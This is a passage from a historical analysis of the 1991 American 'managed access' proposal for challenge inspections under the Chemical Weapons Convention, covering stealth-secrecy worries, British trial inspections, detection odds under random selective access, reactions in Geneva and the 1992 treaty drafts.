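Two agencies responsible for nuclear weapons may have wanted legal arguments for keeping inspectors out of their own buildings, but Stockton's study gave the Defense Nuclear Agency none, since it found no constitutional obstacle at federal sites. The study also ended in November 1991, too late to have shaped the July proposal, although the Energy Department's study shows that officials were worrying about the subject more than a year earlier. The legal objection probably explains why the United States wanted to refuse some inspections on legal grounds, but it can't explain a retreat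 over military bases and weapons laboratories.

### Stealth aircraft and secret programs

The wish to protect military secrets explains that part of the retreat much better. CBW Events' *July 2021 selections* (2021), a chronology of chemical and biological weapons policy, collects the press reports from the summer of 1991. Unnamed Defense Department sources said that Washington had abandoned "anytime, anywhere" to protect radar-evading stealth technology and other advanced military projects. People remembered Newsweek's explanation that stealth aircraft contained spun-graphite cloth treated with special hardening chemicals, and that inspectors who analysed vapour samples might discover the fabric's secret.

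The chemistry is plausible. A material of this kind consists of fibres set in a resin, which a chemical hardener turns solid. Solvents, leftover ingredients and by-products evaporate while the resin sets, and small amounts can keep escaping afterwards. An inspector who pumps workshop air through an absorbent tube will trap some of them. A technician then heats the tube and passes the vapour through a gas chromatograph, a long thin column that separates compounds because they travel through it at different speeds. A mass spectrometer breaks each compound into electrically charged fragments and sorts them by mass. The technician can usually identify the compound by comparing its pattern of fragments with a library of known ones, and this works as well for an aircraft factory's hardener as for traces of nerve agent.

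A foreign engineer could learn from a list of vapours which family of resins the Americans used, and perhaps who might have supplied them. But the list would reveal little about fibres and fillers that don't evaporate, and nothing direct about the weave, the layering or the curing temperatures. An aircraft's radar signature also depends heavily on its shape. The information would have been useful mainly to a country that already had its own stealth programme.

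There was also a technical remedy. Stockton's study recommended, for constitutional reasons, that monitoring equipment at the edge of a site detect only what was relevant to the treaty. The same restriction could protect a stealth workshop if inspectors used an instrument programmed to report only chemicals on the treaty's lists. But such an instrument would miss an unlisted agent, such as the new nerve agent that Mirzayanov disclosed in 1992.

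Stealth was the most vivid example of a broader fear that inspections would expose secrets. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies ran "black" programs, whose existence the government didn't admit. Graham Cooper, technical adviser to the British delegation, pointed out in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that if another state asked to inspect a site whose existence was classified, the government couldn't plausibly deny that the site existed. His examples of sites that could be challenged included a nuclear missile assembly plant, a communications facility and a military command complex. The accusing state would also have the right to send at least one observer. A rival could pick a building it couldn't identify from satellite images, say that it suspected nerve gas, and have someone there within days. At a nuclear weapons plant, even an honest inspector might learn about designs or quantities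 from the size and arrangement of the equipment.

Bernauer had recorded this worry about disguised spying in 1989, but he attributed it mainly to China and to non-aligned countries such as India, Brazil, Argentina and Yugoslavia. He thought it mattered less to the Western and Soviet blocs, whose relations had greatly improved. Two years later the United States made the same complaint. Protecting American secrets had probably been a concern all along, but officials had less reason to mention it while a treaty was still remote.

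Of the three fears, this one seems to have weighed most in the reversal. Defense Department sources gave it as the reason, and it explains why Washington wanted more control over visits even to its own bases, where neither the companies nor the Constitution was an obstacle. But the evidence is limited, because the sources were anonymous and spoke after the decision, and stealth aircraft were a popular example just after their success in the Gulf War. Opponents of the treaty could also have used secrecy as a respectable reason to weaken it.

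Domestic politics also mattered. A diplomat in Geneva told the New York Times that the senators who voted billions for secret programs wanted assurance that those programs would be protected. The administration would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty, so it had a motive to reassure those senators whether or not a vapour sample could reveal much.

The American government had done little to find out how great the danger was. In the Washington Post that July, William Colby, a former director of the CIA, and Elisa Harris wrote that the United States had not yet held a practice challenge inspection under managed access at a "black" site. British officials had run six practice inspections by the end of 1990, including some at sites where nuclear weapons were present, and had concluded that they could let inspectors in and still keep their secrets.

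## Trial inspections and the British idea of managed access, 1988 to 1991

British officials developed managed access largely by trial and error, through practice challenge inspections of their own military sites. In these exercises, a government sends a team to inspect one of its own sites or an ally's under draft treaty rules, while other officials act as the hosts.

Most governments had begun with easier cases. In 1988 the negotiators in Geneva suggested that countries try out inspections in their civil chemical industries. The United States did so in February 1989 at an Akzo Chemicals plant in West Virginia that made a flame retardant. This was a rehearsal for routine inspection under easy conditions. According to the American report (Conference on Disarmament, 1989), the two sides fixed the date three weeks ahead, the plant adjusted its production schedule for the visit, and two of the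 six inspectors worked for the company. The trial showed that chemical engineers could reconcile a firm's records with its tanks and samples, but not what would happen if foreign inspectors arrived at a weapons depot at short notice.

William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the challenge inspections under discussion in Geneva came largely from a British proposal of 1986, but that the detailed procedures still needed much work. In June 1989 he presented the first results of a programme of trial inspections at military facilities (Hansard (1989)).

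### The first two trials

The first trial lasted two days at a depot for conventional ammunition. The site covered about 20 square kilometres and had more than 200 bunkers and explosives huts. A reception team of four met the four inspectors and an official who played the accusing state's representative. After a briefing and a tour by minibus, the inspectors could go anywhere and have any case of ammunition opened. Four inspectors could hardly search 200 buildings in two days, so they chose cases at random.

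The second depot was much smaller, with fewer than 20 storage buildings, but the hosts prepared more thoroughly. They covered displays of sensitive information, briefed the staff and gave the inspectors only a schematic plan of the site. Neither depot held anything secret enough to justify closing a building, so the organisers declared some areas "sensitive" for the exercise and limited or barred access to them.

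The inspectors were warier this time too. Before accepting a tour, they sealed every gate so they could tell whether anyone had driven something out. They then picked buildings and ammunition at random, took soil samples, and compared the drains and pipes with a chart. The hosts answered only questions relevant to chemical weapons, and the inspectors considered this enough for their task.

Both tests were mild. The organisers had invented the secrets at the second depot, so nobody could learn whether inspectors would have discovered a real one. British officials called for more work on managed access and recognised that they still had no guidelines on how much shrouding, or covering of equipment, inspectors should accept. They also urged other countries to try such inspections at their own military sites.

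### Why bargaining made inspectors suspicious

Cooper's December 1990 article drew on all six British trials, including the later ones at nuclear sites. It followed the United Kingdom's longer official analysis from that July, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990).

In the early trials, the hosts gave way only under pressure, and inspectors repeatedly had to fight for access "inch by inch". Cooper wrote that the inspectors found it especially frustrating to win entry to a building and then find it empty. They became more suspicious and demanded more.

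Their reaction was reasonable. An inspector who can't see into a room has to guess why, and if the hosts resist just as hard over an empty shed as over a missile, the inspector can't tell from their resistance what they are protecting. Resisting everywhere also hurts the hosts, because it uses up the inspectors' patience before they reach the places that matter.

Cooper recommended preparing each site in advance. National officials and local staff should work out the smallest part of a missile, aircraft or room that they had to hide, and treat this as their "bottom line". They could first offer the inspectors less access than this allowed, in case that satisfied them, and then allow more in stages until they reached the limit.

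This advice still involves bargaining, and a host who first offers too little access could annoy inspectors, as before. But a host who knows what he must protect can quickly concede everything else. An officer without instructions is more likely to refuse access because he can't tell which secrets matter.

Cooper also argued that being helpful served the host's interests. Inspectors who get sensible explanations will probably leave sooner, and so learn less. Relations tend to be worst during the reception and briefing, so the hosts have to build goodwill during the rest of the visit. But a government with something to hide could be just as friendly, so goodwill is poor evidence of compliance, even though it helps in running an inspection.

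He did not explain what should happen if the inspectors reached the bottom line and still had doubts. The negotiators hadn't settled this either. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, noted that a paper from the 1989 consultations left open whether the inspection team, the head of the treaty organisation or the inspected state would decide a lasting disagreement.

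### Letting the inspectors choose

The British answer to the bargaining problem was random selective access, in which inspectors may enter only a share of the rooms or bunkers but choose which ones. Cooper described its use at two sites.

One site was a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons in a heavily guarded area. The hosts let the inspectors choose 20 percent of the visible bunkers there and enter them. This kept the inspectors from learning how much the whole area held. Cooper argued that it also showed there were no chemical weapons in any of the bunkers, since the hosts couldn't have predicted which ones the inspectors would pick.

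Some of the bunkers the inspectors picked contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited while staff masked certain features, and checks on people going in and out ensured that nothing was removed. The inspectors could see that a bunker held partly covered weapons, but they had no portable instrument for testing what was inside a weapon without opening it, so they couldn't confirm by measurement that the weapons weren't chemical.

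The other site designed, developed and produced components for nuclear weapons. The hosts considered one building there especially sensitive and divided it into some forty zones, whose boundaries didn't always follow the internal walls. The inspectors could enter up to 20 percent of the zones, or eight, again of their own choosing. Staff shrouded many objects in the building. They divided a few very sensitive zones into sub-zones and offered the inspectors access to a percentage of those.

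According to Cooper, these limits prevented the inspectors from working out what the building was for or what types and quantities of material it handled. The test was fairly demanding, because one of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist who would know what to look for. But the British government was judging its own success, and a rival's inspector might already have intelligence about the building that would make a few glimpses more revealing. Repeated visits would also weaken the protection. If inspectors chose eight zones afresh each time, they would on average have seen about two-thirds of the building after five visits.

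### The chance of finding a hidden weapon

Cooper claimed that letting inspectors choose the zones freely "to all intents and purposes" ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. He gave no calculation, but the odds are easy to work out if inspectors choose at random.

Suppose that *v* of the 40 zones contain something illegal and the inspectors pick 8. The number of ways to choose 8 zones from 40, written C(40,8), is about 77 million. The number of choices that miss every guilty zone is C(40−*v*,8). The chance of entering at least one guilty zone is therefore:

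1 − C(40−*v*,8) / C(40,8)

The table below gives the results. The last column shows how a clean inspection should change the opinion of someone who first thought the building equally likely to hold that number of guilty zones or none.

| Guilty zones | Chance that inspectors enter at least one | Remaining suspicion after a clean inspection, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 44% |
| 2 | 36% | 39% |
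| 3 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 69% | 23% |
| 10 | 92% | 7% |

If the illegal material is all in one zone, Cooper's claim is plainly wrong, because the inspectors would miss it four times out of five and finding nothing should barely change their minds. The figures also assume that inspectors recognise the material once they are in the right zone, although it could be under a shroud. Sub-zoning makes the odds worse. Cooper did not give the percentage of sub-zones that inspectors could enter, but if it was again 20 percent, their chance of reaching the one sub-zone that held the material would fall to 4 percent.

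The inspected state also draws the zones. A cheating government could put everything illegal into one of them, which would be easier because the boundaries needn't match the walls. It would be harder if inspectors could redraw some of the zones or insist on a maximum size.

Chemical munitions are bulky, which makes Cooper's claim more plausible for a large stockpile. A government that wanted to use the Office of Technology Assessment's 100 tons of nerve agent would have to put it into weapons. A filled American 155-millimetre artillery shell weighed about 45 kilograms and held roughly 3 kilograms of the nerve agent sarin. At that rate, 100 tons would need more than 30,000 shells, weighing about 1,500 tonnes. That many shells would probably fill several bunkers, so the lower rows of the table would apply. A laboratory developing a new agent, or a small reserve of bulk chemical, could still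 fit in one room.

Despite its name, random selective access lets inspectors use what they know to choose where to look. If a defector has identified a bunker, they can pick it, and their chance of entering it rises from 20 percent to certainty. Inspectors will sometimes have such a lead in a challenge inspection. They can also test soil and drains, as they did in the second British trial, and these may carry traces from places they never enter.

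Deterrence also strengthens the method. A government has to decide whether to hide weapons before it knows which zones inspectors will choose, and getting caught would do it far more harm than an ordinary diplomatic embarrassment. A cautious government might not accept even a 20 percent risk, and a second inspection with a fresh choice of zones would raise the risk to 36 percent for a single zone with hidden weapons. But a government that badly wanted the weapons might take that risk, especially if it expected challenge inspections to be rare.

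Free choice of zones therefore makes it risky to hide a large stockpile at a site that inspectors visit, but it doesn't rule out hiding a small one. Inspectors could also be allowed into more than the 20 percent of zones the British offered. If they could enter half of the forty zones, they would find a single zone with hidden weapons half the time, and at least one of five such zones about 98 percent of the time, but they would also learn much more about the nuclear work.

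### Shrouds, safes and X-rays

Random selective access limited where inspectors went, and the British used other measures to limit what inspectors saw once inside. Staff could lock sensitive papers in safes, log off computers and switch off instruments that displayed data. Cooper thought controlling conversation carefully was the easiest precaution to overlook. An engineer who is nervous or proud of his work can reveal more in a minute of talking than inspectors would learn from looking at the outside of a machine.

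Companies had similar methods for routine inspections. In a West German trial in February 1989, also reported in the papers of the Conference on Disarmament, the firm covered up the names of customers and a supplier in the invoices and production records that inspectors checked, and the reaction conditions in its plant diary. The inspectors could still confirm how much of the chemical the plant had made, and the sensitive documents stayed locked up on the premises.

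Shrouding is harder to apply to weapons, because inspectors need some assurance about what is under the cover. Cooper wrote that each shrouded object or area at the nuclear site was considered too small to contain anything relevant to the treaty. Other arms agreements also used size this way. Greco explained that under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, hosts could refuse access to a container if any of its dimensions was under two metres. That rule works for tanks, but an artillery shell is less than a metre long, so a cover far too small to hide a tank could hide dozens of chemical shells. A size rule for chemical weapons would have to be very strict, or inspectors would have to ignore small numbers of munitions.

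The hosts could also lift part of a shroud or let inspectors use an instrument on the object beneath. Cooper listed three kinds of non-destructive testing for munitions:

- **X-rays** can show the internal structure of a shell and whether it contains a liquid.
- **Ultrasound** sends a pulse of sound through the casing. The echo differs according to whether the filling is liquid or solid.
- **Neutron activation analysis** bombards the munition with neutrons, which make the elements inside give off gamma rays of characteristic energies. Phosphorus or chlorine can point to a chemical agent, while high explosive is rich in nitrogen.

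Cooper thought such equipment would have made it fairly easy to show that the weapons in the air force bunkers weren't chemical. He may have been too optimistic, because the instruments can themselves reveal secrets. An X-ray of a nuclear warhead would show how its parts fit together, which is what the masking was meant to conceal. The hosts would have had to choose a less revealing test or use a device that reported only whether it had found a chemical filling. Inspectors would then have needed a reason to trust the device.

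These measures became the basis for the final treaty's list of permitted measures. British and Norwegian researchers later also studied managed access as a way to let inspectors into sites where states dismantle nuclear warheads, according to *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research*.

### What the British trials could prove

Greco reported that Britain had used random selective access in four trials at military facilities and had concluded that inspectors could work effectively even where nuclear weapons were stored. The trials support half of that conclusion well, by showing that officials could admit inspectors to some of the country's most secret buildings, give them a real choice of where to go, and apparently still protect the most important secrets.

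The trials are much weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a cheat. The government told Parliament in November 1990 that the programme had tested its ability to demonstrate compliance while protecting national security, and had sought lessons for the Geneva negotiations (Hansard (1990)). Cooper did not describe any trial in which the organisers hid mock chemical weapons to test whether the inspectors would find them. The inspectors may have left satisfied, but a well-managed deception can also satisfy an inspector. A better experiment would have used several similar sites, hidden dummy shells at some of them, and counted how often the teams reached the right answer.

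Cooper was also defending his government's policy, but his account is fairly believable because he described the failures of the early trials and his main advice was to show inspectors more than a cautious officer would like.

Britain continued the programme in 1991. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists a February report with Germany on two joint practice challenge inspections and a June report on trials at civil chemical plants.

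### Trials in other countries

Many other governments ran trial challenge inspections. The Conference on Disarmament (1990) received reports that year from the Soviet Union, both German states, the Netherlands, Czechoslovakia and France. East Germany and Czechoslovakia each held a trial at a chemical plant, and the Soviet and Czechoslovak trials included military facilities.

The French trial, in June 1990, was a two-day inspection of an army ammunition depot that the French called "not particularly sensitive", according to the chronology published with Cooper's article. The French concluded mainly that more trials were needed. In August, Canada reported on a trial at a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site in Quebec. Inspectors there studied how the plant consumed a chemical and mixed it into products, whether they could trace the chemical through company records and quality-control data, and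 how doing so would affect confidential business information. The trial was useful for routine inspection of factories but had little bearing on secret military sites.

Poland and the Soviet Union came closer to a real challenge inspection. On 17 and 18 April 1991, Polish inspectors visited two Soviet depots in Poland to check the Soviet Union's declaration that it kept no chemical weapons abroad. Poland had selected both depots. One stored artillery ammunition, and the other stored equipment for protection against weapons of mass destruction.

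They submitted their request 16 hours before arriving at the point of entry and entered the first depot within two hours of their arrival. They gave 15 hours' notice for the second depot. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Six Hundred and First Plenary Meeting* (1991), the Soviet side did not refuse any request for access. The inspectors searched the whole chemical depot but only part of the artillery depot, and found no chemical weapons or traces of them at either.

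This trial showed that a military inspection could begin within a day, even between countries whose relations were changing quickly. It did not test managed access, because the Soviet hosts held nothing back. They had agreed to the inspection beforehand, and an ammunition depot in Poland was probably much less sensitive than a nuclear weapons laboratory at home. The Polish delegation concluded that an inspection request should describe the suspicion as clearly as possible, so that the treaty organisation could send inspectors with the right skills and equipment.

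West Germany had already used a similar right in a real inspection. In August 1990, its military experts entered a Soviet army storage site at Hohenleipisch in East Germany on 24 hours' notice, under an agreement between Bonn and Moscow. They found no chemical weapons and no sign of recent storage.

No American challenge trial appears among the Conference's documents for 1990. That fits Colby and Harris's report about "black" sites, which CBW Events describes as apparently resting on good authority. American officials could have run such a trial in secret, but a bad result would have given them a strong argument against their critics.

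The British results wouldn't have settled the American worry about vapour from stealth aircraft. Shrouds, safes and zones mostly control what inspectors can see. Vapour can still escape from under a cloth covering a wing, and air can move between zones that have no physical barrier. Cooper's list contained no remedy for this, but a trial at an aircraft factory could have shown whether air samples revealed anything secret.

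## The American paper of July 1991

On 13 May 1991 President Bush gave up two positions that had divided the Geneva talks. In his *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (1991), he promised that the United States would renounce the use of chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation against a gas attack, once the treaty entered into force. The United States would also destroy its entire stockpile within ten years of the treaty's entry into force, and would no longer ask to keep a reserve. He proposed that every other state make the same promises, and that members refuse to trade in weapon-related materials with countries that stayed out.

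The Christian Science Monitor reported that the administration now admitted how unpopular the reserve had been in Geneva. The Gulf War had ended less than three months earlier, and many took the change as a sign that conventional firepower was enough to deal with an enemy armed with gas.

Some conservatives disagreed. In *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Spring (1991) urged Bush to withdraw the offer and keep a small arsenal, arguing that countries that ignored the treaty would otherwise be the only ones with chemical weapons. He also wrote that the United States would destroy its weapons even if other nations kept theirs. That was only partly right, since both of Bush's promises depended on the treaty entering into force.

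Challenge inspection was now the main obstacle left in Geneva. *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, added that some countries able to make chemical weapons would probably not ratify while their neighbours had nuclear weapons, but the negotiators could do little about that. Bush had promised "new and effective verification measures" for suspected sites without saying what they were. Observers expected him to move towards the British idea of managed access. The paper his negotiators submitted nine weeks later gave the inspected state much more control than the British had proposed.

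### From request to entry

The United States submitted its text on 15 July as document CD/CW/WP.352, with Britain, Japan and Australia as co-sponsors. Covington, who ran the Joint Staff's branch for the negotiations, described the procedure later that year in an article for army officers.

The accusing government could request an inspection of any place at any time, but it would have to say exactly what violation it suspected and where. It would also have to describe the location in detail and propose a perimeter around it. The two sides could then agree on a provisional perimeter based on that proposal, which might enclose one building or a whole base.

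They would then negotiate a final perimeter for up to six and a half days, while inspectors had no right to enter. They would also write an inspection plan that strictly limited where inspectors could go inside the final perimeter. At a military site, Covington expected the commander to take part directly in these talks and to have a representative among the escorts afterwards.

Under the July 1991 paper, the inspected state would decide if the two sides could not agree. The negotiators' consultations in 1989 had left open who should have the last word. According to Greco, critics objected most to the rule that no final perimeter could be drawn without the inspected state's approval. Covington says that state would also have the final say over what inspectors would see inside the perimeter.

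The inspected state could therefore keep inspectors out of particular buildings or areas, but it had to offer other means of answering their concerns. The paper required it to make "every reasonable effort" to do so, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's August 1991 article *US Stance on Inspections Roils Chemical-Arms Talks*. It could, for example, let inspectors fly over the site or watch from an observation platform. These are weak substitutes for entering a suspected bunker, because aerial photographs might show unusual truck traffic but can't show what is under a concrete roof.

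This arrangement had a recent precedent in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Greco notes that the treaty let a state refuse a challenge inspection if it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no equipment limited by the treaty. American diplomats may have borrowed the idea, since their long review had covered several arms agreements. But that treaty dealt with tanks and aircraft, which are much harder to hide than shells.

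By Covington's account, the plan exempted no category of site from a request, and the host would decide what to close when a request arrived. Press reports sometimes simplified this. Deseret News, summarising a New York Times article of 14 August, reported that the plan would bar inspections at some sites and limit access at others.

An unnamed American official gave The Christian Science Monitor a milder version. He said a state could not stop inspectors from looking at the area they had asked about, and could negotiate only over what they did there. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets the inspected state approve the perimeter and close buildings, unless "looking" includes looking from outside.

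### What a government could do in six and a half days

By the Soviet account, the 1984 proposal provided for access within 24 hours. The version Moscow accepted in 1987 allowed 48 hours, and the July 1991 paper allowed a government to wait up to a week before it had to comply.

A state could empty a depot in a week. Holding 100 tons of nerve agent would take about 30,000 artillery shells, which would weigh about 1,500 tonnes. At 20 tonnes per truck, moving them would take 75 loads, or about 12 a day over six and a half days. The owner could move a small reserve in one night. A production line would be harder to hide because it leaves lasting residues, so the delay would have helped a state with hidden stocks more than one with a hidden factory.

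Inspectors could have limited this danger by watching the exits. In the second British trial, they sealed every gate before accepting a tour. But Covington wrote that the sponsors had still not settled what inspectors could do at the provisional perimeter while the negotiations went on. He also expected commanders to hide sensitive items unrelated to chemical weapons, or even remove them from the site. An inspector at the gate might therefore have seen covered trucks leave a base that was complying with the treaty as well as one that was violating it, and could not have told the two apart without a right to search the trucks.

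### How it differed from the 1984 draft and the British scheme

Covington called the new American position "managed access", the name the British used for their own approach, but the two were quite different. In the trials at nuclear sites that Cooper described, inspectors chose which bunkers or zones to enter, while the American paper allowed the host to choose.

| | American draft, 1984 | British managed access, 1989–90 | July 1991 paper |
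|---|---|---|---|
| Sites open to challenge | Military and other government-owned or government-controlled sites | Any site | Any site |
| Who decides what inspectors enter | The inspectors | The inspectors, within a limited share of sensitive areas | The inspected state, if negotiation fails |
| Can the host keep inspectors out? | No | In part, but even the most secret building in the trials was partly open | Yes, if it offers other means |
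| Main protection for secrets | None specified in Bush's speech | Shrouds, zones and limits on the number entered | A negotiated perimeter, an inspection plan and refusal of entry |

Governments could still request inspections more or less "anywhere, any time", since a challenge could now cover private property too. But once a government had made a request, inspectors no longer had the right to go anywhere at any time.

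A host with the final say could also close the one zone that held something illegal. In the British building with forty zones, the inspectors' chance of entering that zone would then fall from 20 percent to zero, however many other zones they saw.

### The reaction in Geneva

Delegates nicknamed the sponsors the "Gang of Four", after a group of disgraced Chinese leaders. France and Germany, the most vocal critics, wanted inspectors to have stronger rights. Elisa Harris of the Brookings Institution told The Christian Science Monitor that most American allies had received the proposals very poorly. France drafted amendments, which the Soviet Union reportedly supported.

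Even Britain, a co-sponsor, was guarded in its support. On 25 July, according to Hansard (1991), the MP Harry Cohen asked whether the government still supported inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". The Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg replied only that "intrusive challenge inspections" would be an essential part of the treaty. In another answer he described the paper as "US proposals" that Britain, Japan and Australia had co-sponsored. He said that no Western government had complained formally, which is consistent with Harris's account if the allies were complaining informally.

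Harris thought the British preferred their own method of covering sensitive objects and letting inspectors in. Hogg didn't explain why Britain had endorsed a weaker proposal. Britain may have wanted to bring the United States back into the negotiations, where American delegates had gone without instructions for at least a year.

China and the non-aligned countries received the paper more favourably, which Covington called surprising. China's reaction was less surprising than he suggested, because Washington had moved towards the Chinese position. The July 1991 paper used a different method from China's own unpopular plan of 1990, but both gave a suspected state time and a way to keep inspectors out.

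Neither Covington nor The Christian Science Monitor gives China's reasons for supporting the paper. China, like the United States, had nuclear and other military secrets to protect, and it had long worried about spying disguised as inspection. It may also have had chemical weapons to hide. In March 1991 the US Director of Naval Intelligence had publicly named 14 countries outside the two European alliances as having an offensive chemical capability, and GAO lists China among them. American critics concluded that China was hiding chemical weapons, and pointed out that the paper's other supporters included developing countries suspected of secret nuclear programmes. But a state with only lawful secrets would have liked the same rules, so China's support is weak evidence of cheating.

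The non-aligned countries were also less united than Covington's remark implies. At the Conference on Disarmament on 8 August, Nabil Elaraby of Egypt praised as "revolutionary" the idea that states would agree in advance to inspection of any site. He also wanted inspectors to work "in the least intrusive manner" and asked for safeguards against abusive requests. Egypt, too, was on the American list of countries with chemical weapons.

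Argentina's ambassador, Roberto García Moritán, welcomed the paper but criticized its two central features. He said inspectors needed rapid or even immediate access, because any delay would turn a challenge into a "phased warning". He also insisted that access should mean primarily physical access, and that the treaty should define any alternatives in detail. Argentine experts had taken part in a multinational trial inspection at a German air base in May, and he said it had shown that inspectors could be highly intrusive without unduly endangering the host's security.

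Poland called the paper "a good basis" for further work. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, chaired the meeting, so delegates had some reason to be courteous. A government could also call a text a good basis while hoping to change most of it. The chairman of the chemical weapons committee produced a new text on challenge inspection in October (UN's *Article 9, Procedure for challenge inspections* (1991)).

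### "No better than 10 or 15 percent"

Many American commentators sympathised with the wish to protect military technology but thought the paper went too far. According to CBW Events, some argued that its loopholes could make much of the routine inspection system worthless. A cheat could move banned work to an undeclared building and keep inspectors out.

William Colby and Elisa Harris made their complaint about the lack of American trials at "black" sites in the Washington Post on 28 July, under the headline "Look who's barring access to weapons sites". Colby's name carried particular weight because he had been director of the CIA and could hardly be accused of not caring about secrets. American officials did run some trials around this time. Greco, writing in November, mentions two that tested a step-by-step method, in which inspectors started with the least intrusive checks and went further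 only if these left doubts. He does not say that either took place at a secret site.

Representative Martin Lancaster, one of Congress's observers at the negotiations, estimated that the proposal would reduce the treaty's verifiability to "no better than 10 or 15 percent". CBW Events gives no calculation for this figure, and it isn't clear what it is a percentage of. He may have meant the share of violations that inspectors would detect, the chance that one inspection would catch a violator, or just that verifiability would be very low.

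If Lancaster meant the chance of catching a cheat in one inspection, five independent inspections would catch the cheat 41 percent of the time at a 10 percent chance each, and 56 percent of the time at 15 percent. A cautious government might find that risk too high. But inspections under the July 1991 paper would not have been independent. A government that could keep inspectors out of the building where it was cheating during one inspection could do the same during the next four, so the chance of detection would barely rise. Lancaster's estimate is best read as an informed observer's judgement, without any real measurement behind it, that the proposal had ruined challenge inspection.

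### Covington's defence

Covington wrote that the paper's sponsors had purposely weighted it towards the security of the inspected state. He also reported criticisms of the paper, including the charge that the treaty could end up as unverifiable as the Biological Weapons Convention.

He based his defence on the position of a commander whose base was challenged. The treaty would have the force of law, so the commander would have to show that nothing illegal was going on. The commander also had a duty to protect secrets from an international team, which would probably include observers from the accusing state. Covington wanted commanders to know in advance how much they could show and to "hold the line" there. Cooper had likewise advised British hosts to settle their "bottom line", but he wanted them to use it to open as much as possible. Covington also stressed that a host who refused entry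 would still have to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

The unnamed American official added that a country's refusal to let inspectors into a warehouse would be recorded ("it goes into the report"), and that other governments could consider it when judging whether the country had cheated.

How much other states could learn from a refusal depends on how often honest governments refuse. Suppose that they put the chance of cheating at 10 percent before the inspection, and that a cheating state would always refuse. A refusal raises that chance to 69 percent if honest states refuse 5 percent of the time, but only to 18 percent if they refuse half the time. The paper made refusal a normal way to protect stealth aircraft and similar secrets, so honest states would have refused more often and each refusal would have been weaker evidence of cheating. A cheating state could say that the closed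 building held a secret aircraft, and nobody could disprove it from an observation platform.

Covington was more persuasive about the politics of the negotiation. He expected the United States might have to accept more intrusive inspections to keep the treaty credible, and thought the final rules could still be the most intrusive in any arms control agreement. He also listed gaps in the sponsors' text, such as how long inspectors could stay and how many inspections a state would have to accept. This suggests that at least some officials saw the paper as an opening offer, though it doesn't show that the administration had decided what it would concede.

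### Iraq in the same summer

The United States made the proposal while United Nations inspectors were searching Iraq for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under Security Council Resolution 687. Bush had threatened force if Iraq did not comply. A New York Times editorial of 25 July accused him of backing away from the kind of inspection that the UN was demanding of Iraq. It said the proposal "makes a sham" of his professed determination to stop the spread of such weapons.

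Inspectors in Iraq were learning how much a government could hide. Before the Gulf War, Iraq had kept bomb factories secret from international nuclear inspectors, according to the New York Times opinion article *Stop the Nuclear Threat at the Source* (1991). Its declaration of chemical weapons in April 1991 was incomplete, and it supplied a longer list in May after the UN objected. From then on it seems to have cooperated fully on chemical weapons but continued to obstruct the search for its nuclear programme, according to the Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin's *Iraqi CBW Armament and the UN Special Commission* (1991).

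Iraq's biological programme showed how a state with time to prepare could remove evidence. Iraq had declared in April that it had no biological weapons. When inspectors reached the research site at Salman Pak in early August, officials admitted weapons-related work there between 1986 and the autumn of 1990. The officials had already removed a fermenter, and they showed the inspectors the crushed remains of a test chamber at a rubbish dump outside Baghdad. The inspectors concluded that Iraq had deliberately stripped the site of evidence. They still found a hardened cold store well suited to storing microbes in bulk, and they judged that the site could have produced biological weapons on a limited scale.

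García Moritán told the Conference that it should draw lessons from Iraq about physical access and about securing a site before anything could leave it, but he warned against pushing the comparison too far. Iraq had lost a war and had to accept inspections that nobody could demand of the United States. If Iraq joined a chemical weapons treaty under the rules of the July 1991 paper, it could use the week's delay and the final say over access to protect a weapons plant, just as the Pentagon could use them to protect a stealth aircraft.

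## The compromise in the treaty, August 1991 to January 1993

France informally circulated an undated text of amendments to the July 1991 paper. According to CBW Events, the other Western governments and the Soviet Union reportedly supported them. If so, even the co-sponsors of the American text were willing to toughen it.

Sergei Batsanov, a Soviet and then Russian diplomat, chaired the chemical weapons committee that autumn and held consultations open to every delegation. These consultations produced a four-page text on 11 October 1991, CD/CW/WP.371, which the UN catalogue lists as a basis for further work. By 20 January 1992 the delegates had a much longer draft, with the disputed wording in square brackets.

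### The disputes of January 1992

The draft, published by the Conference on Disarmament, shows that the governments were still far apart on how soon inspectors had to get access. The proposed deadlines were 72, 168 and 192 hours. The delegates also disagreed about whether to count from when the accusing state named the site or from when the inspectors landed.

One bracketed clause closely followed the July 1991 paper. The inspected state could meet its duty to provide access by choosing "at least one" of four methods:

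- letting one or more inspectors into parts of the site on the ground
- flying inspectors over it
- letting them look in from a tower, ladder or hoist
- using tamper-evident sensors designed to detect only relevant chemicals

A government that put up a ladder would have complied. A footnote records a proposal to delete the clause.

Other brackets concerned who could stop an inspection and who could watch it. In one version, the treaty's Executive Council, a smaller body elected from the member states, had to approve each request before inspectors set out. In another, the accusing state had a right to an inspection without the Council's approval. Delegates had not settled whether that state also had a right to send an observer.

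The negotiators had also agreed on the right to have an inspection "anywhere without delay" and on most of the protective techniques from the British trials, including shrouds and random selective access. Any alternative perimeter proposed by the inspected state had to enclose the whole area that the accusing state had requested. This made the American demand that the inspected state decide the final perimeter less dangerous, because that state could make inspectors start farther out but could not exclude the suspected building.

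### The chairman's drafts of 1992

On 21 January 1992 the Conference on Disarmament (1992) appointed Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany to chair the committee, with instructions to seek a final agreement that year. Germany had been one of the two most vocal critics of the American paper. According to Risse (1992), von Wagner had already told the Conference about trial inspections carried out with other delegations at a large German chemical works and an air force base. He said they showed that challenge inspections could work even at very large sites, as long as the suspicion was specific and the inspectors had suitable training and equipment.

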